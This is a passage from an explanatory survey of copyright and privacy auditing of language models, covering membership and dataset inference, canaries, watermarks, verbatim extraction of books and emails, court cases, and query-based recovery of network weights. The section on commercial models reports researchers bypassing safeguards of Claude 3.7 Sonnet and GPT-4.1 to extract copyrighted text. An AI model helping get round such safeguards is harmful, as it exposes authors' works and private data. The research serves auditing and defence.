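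Membership tests can also miss works that a developer used. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, consider a developer who paraphrases texts before training on them. They had language models rewrite passages, and kept the versions that best preserved the meaning while sharing few words with the original. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on these paraphrases for three passes and ran nine membership tests using the original passages. The tests performed much worse than on a model fine-tuned on the originals, so a negative result wouldn't clear a developer who might have rewritten its data.

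### Pooling evidence from many passages

Authors usually have more than one passage to test. *Dataset inference*, the method that Maini and colleagues propose, combines weak evidence from hundreds of passages:

1. The author supplies a suspect set of published passages, and a comparison set of similar passages that the developer can't have seen.
2. An arbiter, such as a court-appointed expert, splits each set in half and runs many membership tests on the first halves. Maini and colleagues used 52 tests, many of them variations on one another.
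3. A linear regression learns which combination of the scores best separates the suspect passages from the comparison passages.
4. The arbiter uses this combination to score the second halves, and a t-test checks whether the suspect passages look more like training data on average.

The t-test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two sets came from the same source and the model had trained on neither.

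Pooling passages helps because random variation averages out. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.52, which makes it nearly useless on any single passage. If its scores are normally distributed, members and non-members differ on average by about 0.07 standard deviations. That difference gives a p-value of about 0.06 with 1,000 passages in each set, and about 0.0002 with 5,000.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia models and 20 parts of the Pile. On the largest model, with 1,000 passages per set, all 20 comparisons of training text with unseen text from the same source gave p-values below 0.1, many of them far lower. More than half needed only about 100 passages. When both sets contained only unseen text, no p-value fell below 0.1.

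Pooling makes every difference between the two sets easier to detect, including those that have nothing to do with training. A gap of 0.07 standard deviations caused by subject matter would give the same p-value of 0.0002.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed that dataset inference can easily give a false positive. They shuffled one blogger's posts, fine-tuned a model on some of them, and divided others that it had not been trained on into a suspect set and a comparison set. Dataset inference wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the suspect set, with a p-value of 0.002 for five passages per post and below 0.001 for ten or more. A small classifier given only the text could barely separate the two sets, with an AUC of 0.52 for five passages per post. The false positive is probably partly because passages from the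 same post share a subject, while the t-test treats them as independent.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found similar errors on OLMo 2 models. They used the training part of each of three benchmarks as the suspect set and the test part as the comparison set. Dataset inference flagged all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, but the models had trained on only one, the mathematics problems in GSM8K. It may have flagged the other two because their training and test parts differ in difficulty or style.

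Zhao and colleagues propose a method for authors who have no suitable comparison set. They train a small text generator on part of the author's writing, then give it the openings of other passages to complete. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings the comparison set. Because generated text differs from real text whether or not the target model was trained on the work, they train one classifier to separate the two sets using only the words, and another using the words and the target model's membership scores. If the second classifier does better, the scores must contain information that the first classifier couldn't get from the words, which they take as evidence that the target model was trained on the author's writing.

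On the blog posts, the repaired method gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it hadn't. At a threshold of 0.05, it was also right about all 16 parts of the Pile it was tested on. At the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used, it would have wrongly flagged four of the 16 unseen sets as training data.

The repair needs a lot of text. When Zarzecki and colleagues limited it to 2,000 documents from each source, it was right in only 12 of 32 trials, worse than guessing. The generated endings were so easy to recognise that the membership scores added almost nothing. The repair was right in 23 trials when the generator was trained on nearly all the available text.

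### A random string planted before publication

A *canary* is a made-up string that someone adds to a text so they can check later whether a model was trained on it. A news site might give each article a random nine-digit identifier, or hide a meaningless string in the page's code, where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. The publisher draws the string at random from a list of equally likely alternatives and keeps the others private.

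To run the test, the publisher computes the model's loss on every string in the list and ranks them from lowest to highest. The rule is to claim that the model trained on the canary if it ranks among the first k. If X is the list and |X| the number of strings in it, Zhang and colleagues prove that

FPR ≤ k / |X|

The proof starts with any model that didn't train on the canary. At most k of the strings can be in its top k, so a string drawn at random is one of them with probability at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all the models that the developer might have trained.

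If the canary ranks in the top 5 of 10,000 strings, for example, the false positive rate is at most 5/10,000, or 0.05%. The test doesn't require retraining the model or knowing anything about the rest of its data. The bound holds even if the model happens to rank certain strings highly, because a randomly drawn canary is unlikely to be one of them. There are a billion possible nine-digit identifiers, but the publisher can get the same 0.05% bound by comparing the true one with 9,999 others drawn at random.

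The proof assumes that the publisher's random draw of a string can affect the model only if the model trained on the canary. The string should therefore be meaningless, so that nobody has a reason to discuss it elsewhere. The publisher needs a dated record of the list and the draw, since otherwise it could look at the losses first and then claim to have planted whichever string ranked highest. It must also report every test it ran, because testing 1,000 articles with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% each gives up to a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

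Several canaries can provide strong evidence even if the model has barely memorized any of them. Suppose a publisher plants a canary in each of 20 articles. If the model trained on none of them, each canary has at most a 50% chance of ranking in the better half of its list, and the chance that 18 or more will is about 0.02%. Like dataset inference, this method combines weak evidence from many items, but the publisher's random draws guarantee that the comparison is fair.

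The lemma limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test will detect anything. A string that appeared once among trillions of training tokens may leave no measurable trace, and a developer may remove hidden text when cleaning its data. The test also needs the model's loss on each string, so a court might have to order access. Canaries don't help with works already in circulation without one.

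Strictly, a positive result shows only that the model trained on the canary. If the canary appeared nowhere else, it is usually reasonable to infer that the model also trained on the article around it.

### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads the random signal through the wording of the text. In the scheme Zhang and colleagues describe, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a program generates or rewrites the text to contain more green words than usual. A model trained on enough of this text uses green words slightly more often, which the owner can detect by counting them in the model's output.

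If half the vocabulary is green, 1,000 words of output should contain about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 560 would be nearly four standard deviations above that. If each word were an independent draw, a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But words in real text aren't independent, and a model may happen to use some common green words often. The owner can allow for this by repeating the count with thousands of other random keys and ranking the true key's count among theirs. The rank lemma then applies, with keys in place of strings.

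Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected watermarks with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carried one. That share may be realistic for a company's fine-tuning data, but one author's books make up a far smaller share of a large model's pre-training data. *LexiMark* (2025), which marks text by replacing some of its words, detected fine-tuning with p-values that averaged below 0.05 with only six records per group. But the test compared members with non-members, so a claimant would again need a well-matched set of non-members. Many authors would also object to a program changing their words.

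### Long verbatim output

If a model writes out a long and distinctive passage, the claimant may not need a comparison set, because a model that had never seen the passage would be extremely unlikely to produce it. Zhang and colleagues express this as a rough bound:

FPR ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

Suppose the passage is 50 tokens long and each position has just two equally likely choices. That gives 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, or about 10¹⁵. Even after 1,000 prompts, the chance of a coincidental match would be about one in a trillion.

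The bound is only approximate, because real continuations aren't equally likely and nobody can count them exactly. It still explains which outputs are convincing. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence, since almost any model would do so, and neither is repeating a passage from the prompt. The evidence is strongest when the prompt is short and the output is long and hard to guess. The tester also has to turn off web search, because otherwise a chatbot might copy the passage from a page it has just opened.

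A long match between a model's output and a work shows that the passage was in the training data, but the model could have learned it from a pirated copy or a review that quoted it. A summary is much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and noted that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it might have learned to do this from the books' Wikipedia pages.

### Evidence in court

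Claimants have also used verbatim output from queries as evidence in court. Zhang and colleagues cite the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI as one of several in which the accusers showed they could extract parts of their work from a model.

In Germany, such outputs were central to a judgment of 11 November 2025 by the Munich Regional Court, a court of first instance. GEMA, which manages music rights, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA set up the chatbot as an expert on song lyrics and asked it simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were. According to Förster (2026), the chatbot returned lyrics identical or almost identical to the originals.

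According to the judgment (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), GEMA argued that the chance of a coincidental match becomes negligible once a text is long enough. OpenAI replied that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying its prompts several times and giving the chatbot a special role. It also said that the outputs were inconsistent and that almost all of them contained invented wording. Repeated attempts increase the number of prompts in the rough bound above, but a few more make little difference when a long text has an enormous number of plausible alternatives.

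The court sided with GEMA on this point. According to PwC, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's outputs and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be due to chance. It concluded that the lyrics were reproducibly contained in the models. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court treated this memorisation as reproduction under copyright law.

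OpenAI argued that the lyrics had come from websites that didn't block the crawler, and that the models stored no copy of them. There was therefore little dispute about what the models had trained on, and the outputs helped to settle what they contained. The case didn't test whether queries alone can prove that a work was in the training data.

A US federal court ruled on *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2025 without needing evidence from querying the model. Ertan and colleagues note that the decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

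Records may be even more important for a developer that wants to prove it did *not* use a work, since a model's failure to reproduce a text doesn't show that the text was absent from training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that statistical checks can usually establish only that data was used. It proposes a way to prove use or non-use from evidence saved at each step of training, so the developer would have to start collecting that evidence before any dispute arose.

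## How does recovering training text differ from testing for it?

A membership test starts with the text, but extraction has to get the model to output it, with the right words in the right order. Extraction can still succeed where a membership test does not detect membership, since a model may reproduce a famous passage whether or not it trained on the particular copy being tested.

### Sorting generated text with a membership test

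The two goals meet in an attack on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, weren't looking for any particular record. Their attack has two steps:

1. Generate a large amount of text. They produced 200,000 samples of 256 tokens in each of three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with a high temperature at the start to vary the openings, and from five to ten tokens of text taken from the web.
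2. Rank the samples with a membership score and inspect those near the top.

They tried six scores, including perplexity, the zlib test and a comparison with a smaller GPT-2 model. Three sets of samples and six scores gave 18 rankings, and they chose 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each. They then searched the web for the text and asked OpenAI to check it against the training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 were distinct pieces of memorised training text. The table shows how many of each hundred were memorised under three of the scores:

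| Score | Empty prompt | Varied openings | Openings from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Comparison with a small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Perplexity did badly because it favoured repetitive text, such as "I love you" over and over, which the zlib test moves down the list.

GPT-2's loss on its training text was only about 10% lower than on other text, so a membership test on randomly chosen pages would have been weak. The extraction attack still works because the attacker can look only at the most extreme cases.

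Much of the recovered text was common material such as news headlines and software licences, but 16 samples contained private individuals' contact details, and some memorised strings each appeared in only one document. GPT-2's training made about 12 passes over the data, so even those strings came up repeatedly. The best result, 67%, measures precision, not how much of the training data the attack recovered or how much memorised text the model never generated.

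Nasr and colleagues applied the idea on a much larger scale in 2023. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) credits them with extracting gigabytes of training data from various language models, and with a way around ChatGPT's safeguards that made it output more of its training text. They couldn't check the results against ChatGPT's training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a collection of text the model had probably trained on. The longest run was slightly over 4,000 characters.

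### Starting from the true opening

Researchers usually measure *discoverable extraction* to find out whether a model would reveal a particular passage. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. They usually use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, so a single attempt gives a yes or no.

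The tester needs the whole passage, as in a membership test, so they learn nothing new about its contents. The result estimates what someone with only the opening could recover.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single attempt with greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token, can fail to recover text that the model can produce. In one example, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked the correct token first at 49 of the 50 positions in a passage's ending and second at the other. Greedy decoding picked the wrong token there, and the rest of the output diverged from the passage. With sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the exact ending.

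They therefore define *(n, p)-extraction*. A passage is (n, p)-extractable if n independent attempts have at least a probability p of producing the exact ending at least once. Let q be the chance of the exact ending in one attempt. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the number needed is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

For the passage above, q is 0.162, and a 90% chance of success takes about 13 attempts. If q is 10⁻⁵, it takes

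n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 230,000

Researchers can calculate q without making all these attempts if they can get the model's probability for each token of the true ending and multiply those probabilities together. This product falls quickly as the ending gets longer. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, q is only about 0.5% for a 50-token ending.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data:

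| Model | Extracted by one greedy attempt | Extracted by sampling, with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 3.1% | 16.1% |

Most emails remain unrecovered even with unlimited attempts, because sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step can never produce an ending that contains any other token. With few attempts, sampling can do worse than greedy decoding. On the smaller model, sampling needed more than 17 attempts before the number of emails with an even chance of appearing matched the number that greedy decoding had extracted.

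A model might produce an ending by chance, so the researchers ran the same test on emails from a spam collection that the model hadn't trained on. With 500,000 attempts and p = 0.9, the rate was 0.3%, against 4.4% for the Enron emails. Spam differs from office email in other ways too, so the comparison is rougher than one between matched texts, but the gap is large.

Requiring an exact match misses near-copies. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact ending. It also had a 14.8% chance of producing one slightly altered version and a 6.7% chance of producing another, so its chance of producing an exact or close copy was at least 35.8%. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) propose counting all such versions together.

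There are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token ending, so checking every version is impossible. One can instead use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the likeliest partial continuations at each step, and add up the probabilities of the close copies it finds. This total is a lower bound on the true probability, because the search can miss some copies. With a threshold of 0.1%, including close copies raised the extractable share of Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

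### Why a detectable record may be impossible to extract

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues compared the two risks directly in their LiRA experiments on language models. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA scored most strongly as members of a 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were members. The researchers then computed how likely the model was to produce the second 50 tokens of each record when given the first 50. They found no member that they could extract with meaningful probability, and calculated that even the easiest would take over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

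That figure is less certain than the general result. The record's reported negative log-probability of about 5 gives 230,000 attempts if the logarithm is base 10, but only about 340 if it is natural. The model was also small and had trained on each record once, so the experiment doesn't show that extraction would be as hard with larger models.

A record can be easy to detect but practically impossible to extract. Suppose that training on a passage raises the probability of each of its last 50 tokens from 0.25 to 0.40. The probability of the whole ending then rises from about 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. If reference models trained without the passage never come close to the higher probability, this ten-billion-fold increase is excellent evidence of membership. However, 10⁻²⁰ is still far too low for the model to generate the ending in practice.

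A famous quotation can be the opposite case. A model might have learned it from many websites and give its ending a probability of 0.36 without training on the book it comes from. Adding the book might raise this to 0.40. A membership test for the book would have only that small difference to detect, but the model would produce the ending in more than a third of attempts either way.

This distinction explains why, as Liu and colleagues prove, limiting one risk doesn't limit the other. Membership inference measures what the attacker gains from the model. If the attacker succeeds with probability p₁ when using the model and p₀ without it, the advantage is

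(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

For extraction, only p₁ matters. If a chatbot reproduces a publisher's novel, the publisher has the same complaint whether or not the text was easy to find elsewhere.

The difference affects what a formal privacy guarantee is worth. *Differential privacy* is a way of training, usually by adding noise, that limits how much any one record can change the probability of any result. A number ε sets the limit, and smaller values are stricter. Leaving out a small correction term, Liu and colleagues use the following bound on the chance of reconstructing a record:

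p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)

With ε = 1, a random password that an attacker could guess once in a million attempts stays hard to recover, because p₁ can be at most about 2.7 in a million. If the attacker could already produce a passage half the time, p₁ could be as high as 73%. The guarantee is therefore useful for secrets that appear in one record, but of little use for widely quoted text. p₀ is also hard to estimate accurately for ordinary prose.

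Liu and colleagues' experiments on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Enron emails fit this explanation. The plain loss and Min-K% tests correlated more closely with extraction risk than the zlib and reference-model tests did. Loss depends directly on how likely the model is to produce a passage. The zlib and reference-model tests correct for how predictable the passage is in general, which makes them better suited to testing membership but less informative about extraction. The zlib test could still work best in the earlier GPT-2 attack because the model had already produced the text, and the test was only needed to judge whether that text came from the training data.

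Researchers have found that an attacker could extract some text that was not in a model's training data with few queries, so an audit that tests only for membership could miss some of the text the model is most likely to output.

Their proposed alternative, *(l, b)-inextractability*, holds if an attacker would need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any run of l tokens from a protected set of texts. With b = 20, that is about a million queries. To allow for different sampling settings, they use the rank of each correct token. An attacker who can change the settings can raise the probability of a first-ranked token to 1, but a second-ranked token to no more than 1/2 and a third-ranked token to no more than 1/3. Multiplying these limits gives a ceiling on q. For the Pythia passage with one second-ranked token, the ceiling is 50%, compared with 16.2% under the fixed settings. This estimate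 is deliberately cautious, because no real attacker would know the ranks in advance.

### Books in open-weight models

Averages over a training set can hide large differences between works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of the models were trained on.

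They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they took 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would generate the next 50. They counted those 50 tokens as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%.

The next table uses two stricter thresholds and shows the share of each book covered by endings the model would produce with at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on Books3.

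| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorised little of most books. Even for the larger Llama 3.1 model, only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable. The model could have this average and still have memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, so an author can't use it to judge how much of a particular book was memorised.

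An extraction attempt may also fail just because the prompt was too short. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

To check for false alarms, they tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no ending reached the threshold probability of one in a thousand. In one of these novels, the most likely other ending had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, far below the threshold.

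These measurements require a copy of the book. To test whether Llama 3.1 could produce the text without one, Cooper and colleagues prompted it with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of *Harry Potter*. They generated the rest with beam search, feeding the model its own output as it went. When generation would have stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Beam search needs more control over the model than commercial APIs usually give.

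### Books in commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, using only the text the models returned. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

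Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. The researchers had to bypass safeguards to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to do so, and they adjusted the settings for each model to recover as much text as possible. Their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest matching stretch | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
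|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The settings and methods differed, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more from it by starting again at each chapter. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to recover. Most runs on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, although Claude produced nearly all of *1984* as well.

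None of the four models got past the first step with the control, a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. The same happened with *The Duchess War*, which is in Books3 and came out long before, so this step can also fail for a book the models may have trained on.

When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and similar events, but no passage was close enough to the book's text to count as a reproduction.

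### Plausible guesses about a person

A model can also produce a plausible value for one field of a record without having memorised it. *Model inversion* reconstructs a typical example of something the model has learned. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues give the example of recovering a blurred image of a person from a face-recognition model. The image may look like the person without matching any training photograph, whereas their own attack tries to recover exact text.

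In *attribute inference*, the questioner knows most of a record and wants a missing part. With the hospital's drug model, for example, someone might know nine of the man's ten measurements and that the drug helped him. They can try different values for the tenth, see which make the model predict that the drug would help, and favour values common among patients. Like the model's prediction that the drug would help him, the guess relies on patterns across many patients and not on his own record.

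A success rate therefore means little without a baseline. If 60% of patients have a condition, someone who always guesses it is right 60% of the time. By the formula above, an attacker who is right 64% of the time has an advantage of (0.64 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.1. Even that advantage could come from a general pattern the model has learned, such as a link between the condition and age. To isolate the effect of one patient's record, a researcher would have to make the same guess using models trained without that record.

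Lehman and colleagues ran into this problem in 2021 with language models that fill in missing words. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports that they tried to infer patients' conditions from their names, and names from conditions. Always guessing the most frequent answer worked better than any attack that used the model. They also had the models generate sentences, and only 4% of those containing a patient's name also contained one of that patient's true conditions. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since many patients have the same common conditions.

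## When can queries recover a whole network's weights?

To recover a model's parameters, an attacker chooses the most informative inputs, rather than starting from a particular record, and works out the weights from the replies. A few dozen queries are enough for the simplest models. Neural networks take from tens of thousands to billions of queries, and researchers have done this only for networks far smaller than a language model.

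### Solving for the weights

The eleven-query method for the hospital's logistic regression, which comes from Tramèr and colleagues, is easier to follow with two features. If the model returns a probability p, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and three queries give all three unknowns:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Reply p | log(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
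| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ = −0.5 |

Any three inputs that don't lie on one line would work. The attacker can then predict the model's output for a fourth input, (1, 1). The sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the model should return 0.622.

Tramèr and colleagues recovered a series of such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries depends only on how many features the model has, not on the size of its training set.

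The weights of neural networks are harder to recover because these networks have hidden layers between the input and the output. Each hidden layer consists of *neurons*, which add up their weighted inputs and apply a non-linear function to the sum, so the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network to match the replies of a target with the same shape, which had 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns. With 11,125 queries, the copy gave the same label as the target on 99.96% of test records. However, high agreement doesn't show that the attacker has found the target's weights.

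### Finding the bends

Networks of ReLU neurons, which replace negative sums with zero, allow a more exact method. Take a network with one input and one neuron:

f(x) = 1.5 × ReLU(2x − 6) + 0.5

Below x = 3, the neuron outputs zero and f stays at 0.5. Above 3, f rises by 3 for every unit of x. An attacker who queries 1, 2, 4 and 5 gets 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 6.5. The line through the last two points meets the flat part at x = 3, where the neuron switches on. The slope of 3 is the product of the neuron's incoming weight, 2, and its outgoing weight, 1.5.

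Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended this to networks with many inputs and several layers. The attacker searches along a random line for a point x where the slope changes, then queries just to either side of it in a chosen direction Δ:

[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε = a × |w · Δ|

Here ε is a tiny step, w is the list of the neuron's incoming weights, and a measures how strongly the neuron affects the output. The other neurons behave linearly near x, so their contributions cancel.

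Suppose the neuron has incoming weights of 2 and −1, and a is 1.5. The formula gives 3 when the attacker changes only the first input and 1.5 when they change only the second, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. Changing both together gives 1.5, but would give 4.5 if the weights had the same sign. The weights therefore have opposite signs, and their ratio is 2 to −1.

The attacker still doesn't know whether the weights are 2 and −1 or −2 and 1, because the bend is the same size whichever side the neuron is active on. The attacker can find out by changing the input so that only this neuron's sum changes. The output then stays constant on the side where the neuron is inactive. This works if the layer has no more neurons than inputs and the attacker can control each neuron separately, which becomes difficult deeper in the network.

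Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output and repeat the process on the second. Bends from different layers are mixed together, but the attacker can identify those from the first layer because two bends caused by the same first-layer neuron give the same weight ratios, while bends from deeper neurons give inconsistent ones. Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover, so they refined each layer's weights before moving on.

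Their largest target was a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. They recovered it in under an hour with about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most 3 parts in 100 million on any valid input.

### Networks that no query can tell apart

The attacker in the one-neuron example can't recover the incoming weight of 2 and the outgoing weight of 1.5 separately, because rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the output unchanged.

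Queries also can't determine the order of the neurons, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. A layer of 128 neurons has about 10²¹⁵ possible orders. To compare a copy's weights with the target's, researchers therefore first match up the neurons and put them on a common scale.

An attacker who sees only labels also cannot determine the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 10 makes it much more confident but leaves every label unchanged, so a copy could match the target's label on every input and still give the wrong probabilities.

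### From logits to labels

The 2020 attack needed the network's raw output, and the time it took to find the signs of the weights could grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced faster ways to find the signs. One method compares how much the output changes on each side of a bend, since the change tends to be larger on the side where the neuron is active. The time and the number of queries then grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The paper applied the attack to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

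With labels alone, the attacker can't measure slopes and sees only where the label changes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first attack to recover an equivalent ReLU network in this setting. Its experiments covered networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) notes that these networks had at most four hidden neurons, so almost all the parameters must have been weights on the inputs. The earlier attack also took exponential time.

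The newer attack takes polynomial time and relies on the shape of the decision boundary, where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. With two inputs, it is a line with kinks. Suppose the attacker follows the boundary and finds kinks at (1, −1) and (2, 1), both caused by the same first-layer neuron. That neuron must switch along the straight line through these points, which is 2x₁ − x₂ − 3 = 0. Its two weights and bias are therefore in the ratio 2 to −1 to −3.

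The signs are again the hardest part to recover. The attacker walks along the decision boundary in both directions from a kink and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. That bend tends to be closer on the side where the neuron is active, but not always, so the attacker must repeat the comparison at 100 to 1,000 points for each neuron.

### Is the label-only attack always polynomial?

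Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that the attacker may almost never see some neurons switch between active and inactive. If a neuron is active on a share p of inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is about 2 in a million for a neuron that is inactive on one input in a million.

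Researchers trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer to classify digits and clothing. The probability that a layer's least changeable neurons switched fell roughly exponentially with the layer's depth. The number of kinks the attack found for a neuron was nearly proportional to how often that neuron switched.

An attacker can safely leave out a neuron that never turns on, because it adds nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always on does affect the output, so leaving it out distorts the weights the attacker calculates for the next layer. In Ito and colleagues' tests, collecting more points reduced this error only up to a limit.

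Their solution, *cross-layer extraction*, uses the fact that a ReLU neuron that is always on passes its sum to the next layer unchanged. The attacker can therefore work out the neuron's effect from the bends of neurons in that layer. The copy then matches the target on inputs that keep the neuron on, which may be almost every input anyone tries.

The evidence for exponential growth comes from experiments with random inputs, so it doesn't rule out a better way of searching for rare switches. But the claim that the attack takes polynomial time assumed such switches would be easy to find, and they weren't in these trained networks.

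### An attack on trained networks

Until 2026, nobody had shown the whole label-only attack working on deep trained networks through queries alone. The 2024 experiments on trained networks read some of the network's internal values directly. A later demonstration used only queries, but on an artificial network whose weights the researchers had chosen in a way that made the signs easier to find.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) closed this gap with a method that finds the signs without extra queries. When a neuron is active, its weights help determine the tilt of the decision boundary, so across many kinks the angle between the weights and the boundary varies more on the active side. In a separate test with 50 kinks per neuron and exact data, the method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, compared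 with 337 for the older walking method.

They then attacked four classifiers with 16 neurons in each hidden layer, and compared the copies with the originals on 100,000 inputs of Gaussian random noise:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
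| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of noise inputs. The recovered network may match the original less closely on real pictures than on noise, because real pictures might activate some of the missing neurons more often.

These networks have only about 14,000 parameters, so the attack took roughly 400,000 queries per parameter for the smaller ones and 7.5 million for the larger. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per thousand queries, the full attack would cost about $2.7 million for the smaller networks and $53 million for the larger. Nearly all of the queries are used to find kinks. Each kink takes about 265,000 queries because the attacker has to measure the boundary's tilt in all 784 input directions on both sides of it. Ito and colleagues collected 20,000 kinks for the smaller networks and 400,000 for the larger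 ones.

### Which assumptions remain?

Ito and colleagues still assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons and can send any real numbers as input. They also assume that the network is a fully connected ReLU network that calculates with high precision. Other 2026 papers remove some of these assumptions.

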